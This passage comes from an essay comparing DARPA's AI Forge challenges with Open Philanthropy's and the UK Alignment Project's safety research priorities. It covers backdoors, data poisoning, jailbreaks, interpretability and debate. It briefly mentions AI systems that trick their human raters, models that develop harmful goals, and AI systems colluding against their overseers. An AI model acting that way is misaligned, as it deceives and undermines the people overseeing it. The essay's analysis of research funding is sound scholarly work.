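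AI Forge limits projects to one year, which favours teams that already have staff and methods. At full size, a project could spend almost 14 times as much in that year as a typical $330,000 robustness grant from Open Philanthropy provided annually. But that grant lasted three years, long enough to support a doctoral student through most of a thesis. In 12 months, a professor can't easily hire a student, let her learn a new subject and allow time for her first ideas to fail. DARPA also asked universities about their past achievements in its chosen subjects and whether they had ever completed a government subcontract within 30 days, which favours established teams too. The first projects will therefore probably extend existing lines of research.

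Some of the people who built the field outside the companies can't lead a project. Redwood Research and FAR AI could take part only as partners of a university. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and every foreign participant needs approval before the pitch stage. Because US computer science has so many foreign doctoral students, the approval requirement could add paperwork for many of the laboratories that apply.

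In late August 2026 the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The first round had closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, but DARPA appears not to have announced any awards by early October, so the programme's effect on research can still only be predicted.

DARPA's 1 June announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), promised a review of the challenges every six months, and they have already changed. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second round, down from 15. Only two are on interpretability: predicting failures early enough to act, and establishing what caused them. Automated explanation no longer has its own challenge, and checking AI-generated science has moved to a new group called AI assurance. Frequent revision helps in a field that changes this fast, but a team that wins money for automated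 interpretability in the first round may have no obvious challenge to apply for when its year of funding ends.

### How far the two lists match

The table lists AI Forge's ten original challenges on interpretability and robustness alongside the closest areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. The last column names some of the early supporters of related research.

| AI Forge challenge | Closest area in the 2025 call | Early support for related research |
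|---|---|---|
| Internal causes of behaviour | Practical uses of interpretability | NSF and DARPA at MIT; Open Philanthropy through Redwood |
| Failures that build up over many steps | None close | Unclear |
| Automated explanations | None close | NSF and the Defense Department at MIT; Redwood and FAR AI |
| Explaining AI agents | None close | DARPA, for simpler agents |
| Checking science beyond human expertise | AI systems that trick their human raters | OpenAI |
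| Poisoned training data | Backdoors | IARPA |
| Attackers who adapt | Jailbreaks | Air Force and companies at Berkeley |
| Defending groups of agents | None close | Unclear |
| Protecting systems that keep learning | None close | NSF, through computer-security research |
| Credible tests of robustness | None close | DARPA |

Four of the ten have a reasonably close counterpart, but philanthropy funded the topic first in only some of those cases. IARPA, for example, started its TrojAI programme on backdoors years before the foundation listed the subject as a favourite.

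DARPA supported causal interpretability experiments by David Bau's former group at MIT and by Meng and colleagues before Redwood's study of the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2, which philanthropy almost certainly paid for. So although causal interpretability looks like the foundation's best case for having funded a topic first, DARPA may have been returning to research it had helped to fund when it asked for causal methods in 2026.

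Philanthropy has a somewhat better claim to having funded automated interpretability first. Redwood and other nonprofits supported the first program for finding circuits automatically in a language model. But Network Dissection had automatically labelled the units of image classifiers in 2017 with government support, and in May 2023 OpenAI published a method for using one language model to describe the units of another.

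The shared terms have mixed origins too. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal values:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

A researcher can get *v* by taking the average internal values for one kind of text, such as true statements, and subtracting the average for the opposite kind. The number α sets the strength of the push. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up, published work on "steering vectors" in 2022. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas's group at Harvard described a related method in June 2023, about seven months before the date of its grant from Open Philanthropy. In October 2023, a team led from the Center for AI Safety, which had already received general support from Open Philanthropy, introduced "representation engineering" as a broader name for reading and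 changing a model's internal values.

Goal misgeneralization is the clearest example of an idea that safety researchers promoted before US agencies adopted it. Lauro Langosco and colleagues first posted the standard demonstration in 2021. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, as competently as before. Open Philanthropy described the same kind of failure in its 2021 request for proposals, and NSF used similar wording in the programme the two funded jointly. By 2026, though, Google DeepMind researchers had also published on goal misgeneralization, and anyone at a company workshop could have suggested it.

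Some invented numbers show why such overlaps are weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the foundation did or didn't influence DARPA's list. If it did, the chance of seeing this much shared vocabulary might be 90 per cent. If it didn't, the chance might still be 70 per cent, because DARPA's advisers read the same papers. The overlap then raises the probability of influence from 50 per cent to

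0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56 per cent.

A record of who proposed each challenge would be far more informative. The foundation's ideas could have arrived by several routes. NSF had already worked with the foundation, and by 2026 some researchers whose early work the foundation supported had moved to AI companies. Any influence through those researchers would be impossible to tell apart from the companies' own.

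Contact between AI Forge and the safety community is easier to document. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, reproduces a letter from Matthew Marge, the DARPA programme manager. The people who posted it called the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use. But the letter announced a finished list of topics, so it is evidence that DARPA sought applicants from this community, not topics.

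### AI Quantified and the Alignment Project

DARPA had another programme in this area before Open Philanthropy's call. In 2024 it invited proposals for AI Quantified, through which it seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can and can't do. A test score shows how a system did on the examples in the test. DARPA wants a theory that also shows when the result will carry over to other tasks.

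This is close to the foundation's interest in rare misbehaviour, since both are about conduct that testers can't observe directly. DARPA had been asking for evidence of safety in learning-enabled systems since 2017, when it started Assured Autonomy, so the timing gives no reason to think that it borrowed the topic. However, AI Quantified funded some of the same researchers as the foundation. It was one of the nine funders of the paper on interpretability agents by Haklay and colleagues, four of whom had support from Coefficient Giving. The two funders supported this project in the same period, so neither was simply following the other.

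In Britain, government and philanthropy put money into the same fund. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. Its partners included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, the philanthropic funders Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures, and the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million, and Amazon also offered computing. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute had also announced the first 60 projects, in eight countries.

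Interpretability is one of the Alignment Project's topics. Others come from subjects with less history in AI safety, including computational complexity, cryptography, game theory and cognitive science. The institute hoped to bring in specialists from these subjects. A grant to a cryptographer who had never worked on AI would do well on the change-of-topic test, but as with AI Forge, it is too early to know whether the recipients will stay in the field. The other-funders test is also hard to apply, because a company, a charity and two governments can all claim credit for the same project.

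The institute did not wait for philanthropy to show it what to fund. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) referred applicants to three schemes that the institute was already running. Both funders were interested in debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges them. Supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, proposed the method with two colleagues at OpenAI in 2018. The government and the foundation therefore both adopted an idea from an AI laboratory, although Open Philanthropy was then one of OpenAI's donors.

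### What a sponsor's purpose changes

Two funders may use the same word for a topic but want different research. On backdoors, Open Philanthropy was mainly worried about models that develop harmful goals by accident. It treated finding a deliberately planted backdoor as practice for catching such models, and wanted the team planting it to have full control of the model's parameters. Studies in which the attacker can change only some of the training labels would get lower priority or might not qualify. DARPA is worried about an enemy who slips a few files into a huge training set, so its researchers have to limit the damage from data they can't fully check.

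The difference is just as large for unlearning, which means making a model forget something. Open Philanthropy wanted to remove dangerous knowledge, for instance about virology, so thoroughly that even someone with the model's parameters couldn't recover it. DARPA wants to remove the effects of malicious data from a system that keeps learning in the field, without retraining it from scratch. The two also differ on jailbreaks, since Open Philanthropy preferred to study ordinary inputs that unintentionally trigger bad behaviour, while DARPA defines robustness as resistance to "a thinking adversary".

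Because its purpose is military, DARPA also wants explanations tailored to users in different roles, and tests based on their missions. A general benchmark might measure whether an explanation identifies the right part of a model, while a mission-based test could measure whether a commander with 30 seconds to approve a drone's new route makes a better decision with the explanation than without it. The foundation's list includes neither tailored explanations nor mission-based tests, but both go back to DARPA's XAI programme.

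A sponsor can also settle a question in advance to suit its own needs. A system that keeps learning during use is harder to protect, because an attacker can feed it bad data for months. An independent researcher might ask whether the armed forces should use such systems. In its guide, DARPA starts from the position that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to deal with the weaknesses. They could still find that the weaknesses have no good solution, but the call gives them little reason to propose studying whether to avoid the technology.

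David Widder, Sireesh Gururaja and Lucy Suchman made a broader version of this criticism in "Basic Research, Lethal Effects" (2024). They read Defense Department funding calls addressed to AI researchers between 2007 and 2023 to see how the wording changed and what the department hoped to do with the results. They argue that calls for basic research still drew academics into work on fighting wars, while the word "basic" let those academics avoid thinking about how the military would use their work. They also describe the department repeatedly praising a technology, admitting to one remaining problem and using that problem to justify more research.

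AI Forge fits the pattern fairly well. DARPA begins with AI systems entering military use and presents their unreliability as a problem for universities to solve. But Widder and colleagues studied the department's calls for research, which researchers don't always follow. The Air Force money behind Carlini and Wagner's attacks produced software that anyone could use to test a defence. AI Forge requires teams to share their results under permissive open-source licences, so a hospital could use a method that DARPA commissioned for military use. The sponsor's purpose probably affects which problems researchers choose more than it affects who benefits from the solutions.

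Philanthropy raises the opposite worry, that a few donors and their advisers will set a field's agenda without answering to voters. Open Philanthropy said that its 2025 list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew, which lends this worry some support. It also discouraged proposals for more transparent kinds of language model. If one foundation pays for most of a field's independent research, discouraging a subject can keep it small for years. However, the foundation was open to ideas outside its list, and researchers could turn to other sponsors. Guide Labs, the company that Julius Adebayo co-founded, builds models of roughly the kind the foundation discouraged.

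A wider survey of experts offers a partial check on the priorities of philanthropic and government funders. In 2025, Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, surveyed 53 specialists about 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. The specialists rated each area's importance and how much progress extra money could bring. More than half of the ten areas with the highest combined scores were about testing models for dangerous capabilities. The survey is less useful for finding neglected areas, because an important, tractable area may already be well funded.

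Delaney and colleagues' study of company research comes closer to measuring neglect, and one of the gaps they identified was the safety of many AI systems interacting. None of Open Philanthropy's 21 areas was specifically about this, although it did want tests of whether AI systems could collude against their overseers. DARPA made the defence of groups of agents one of its original 15 challenges. AI Forge may have its best chance of starting a new line of research here, if it pays for work on the problem by people who weren't already studying it.
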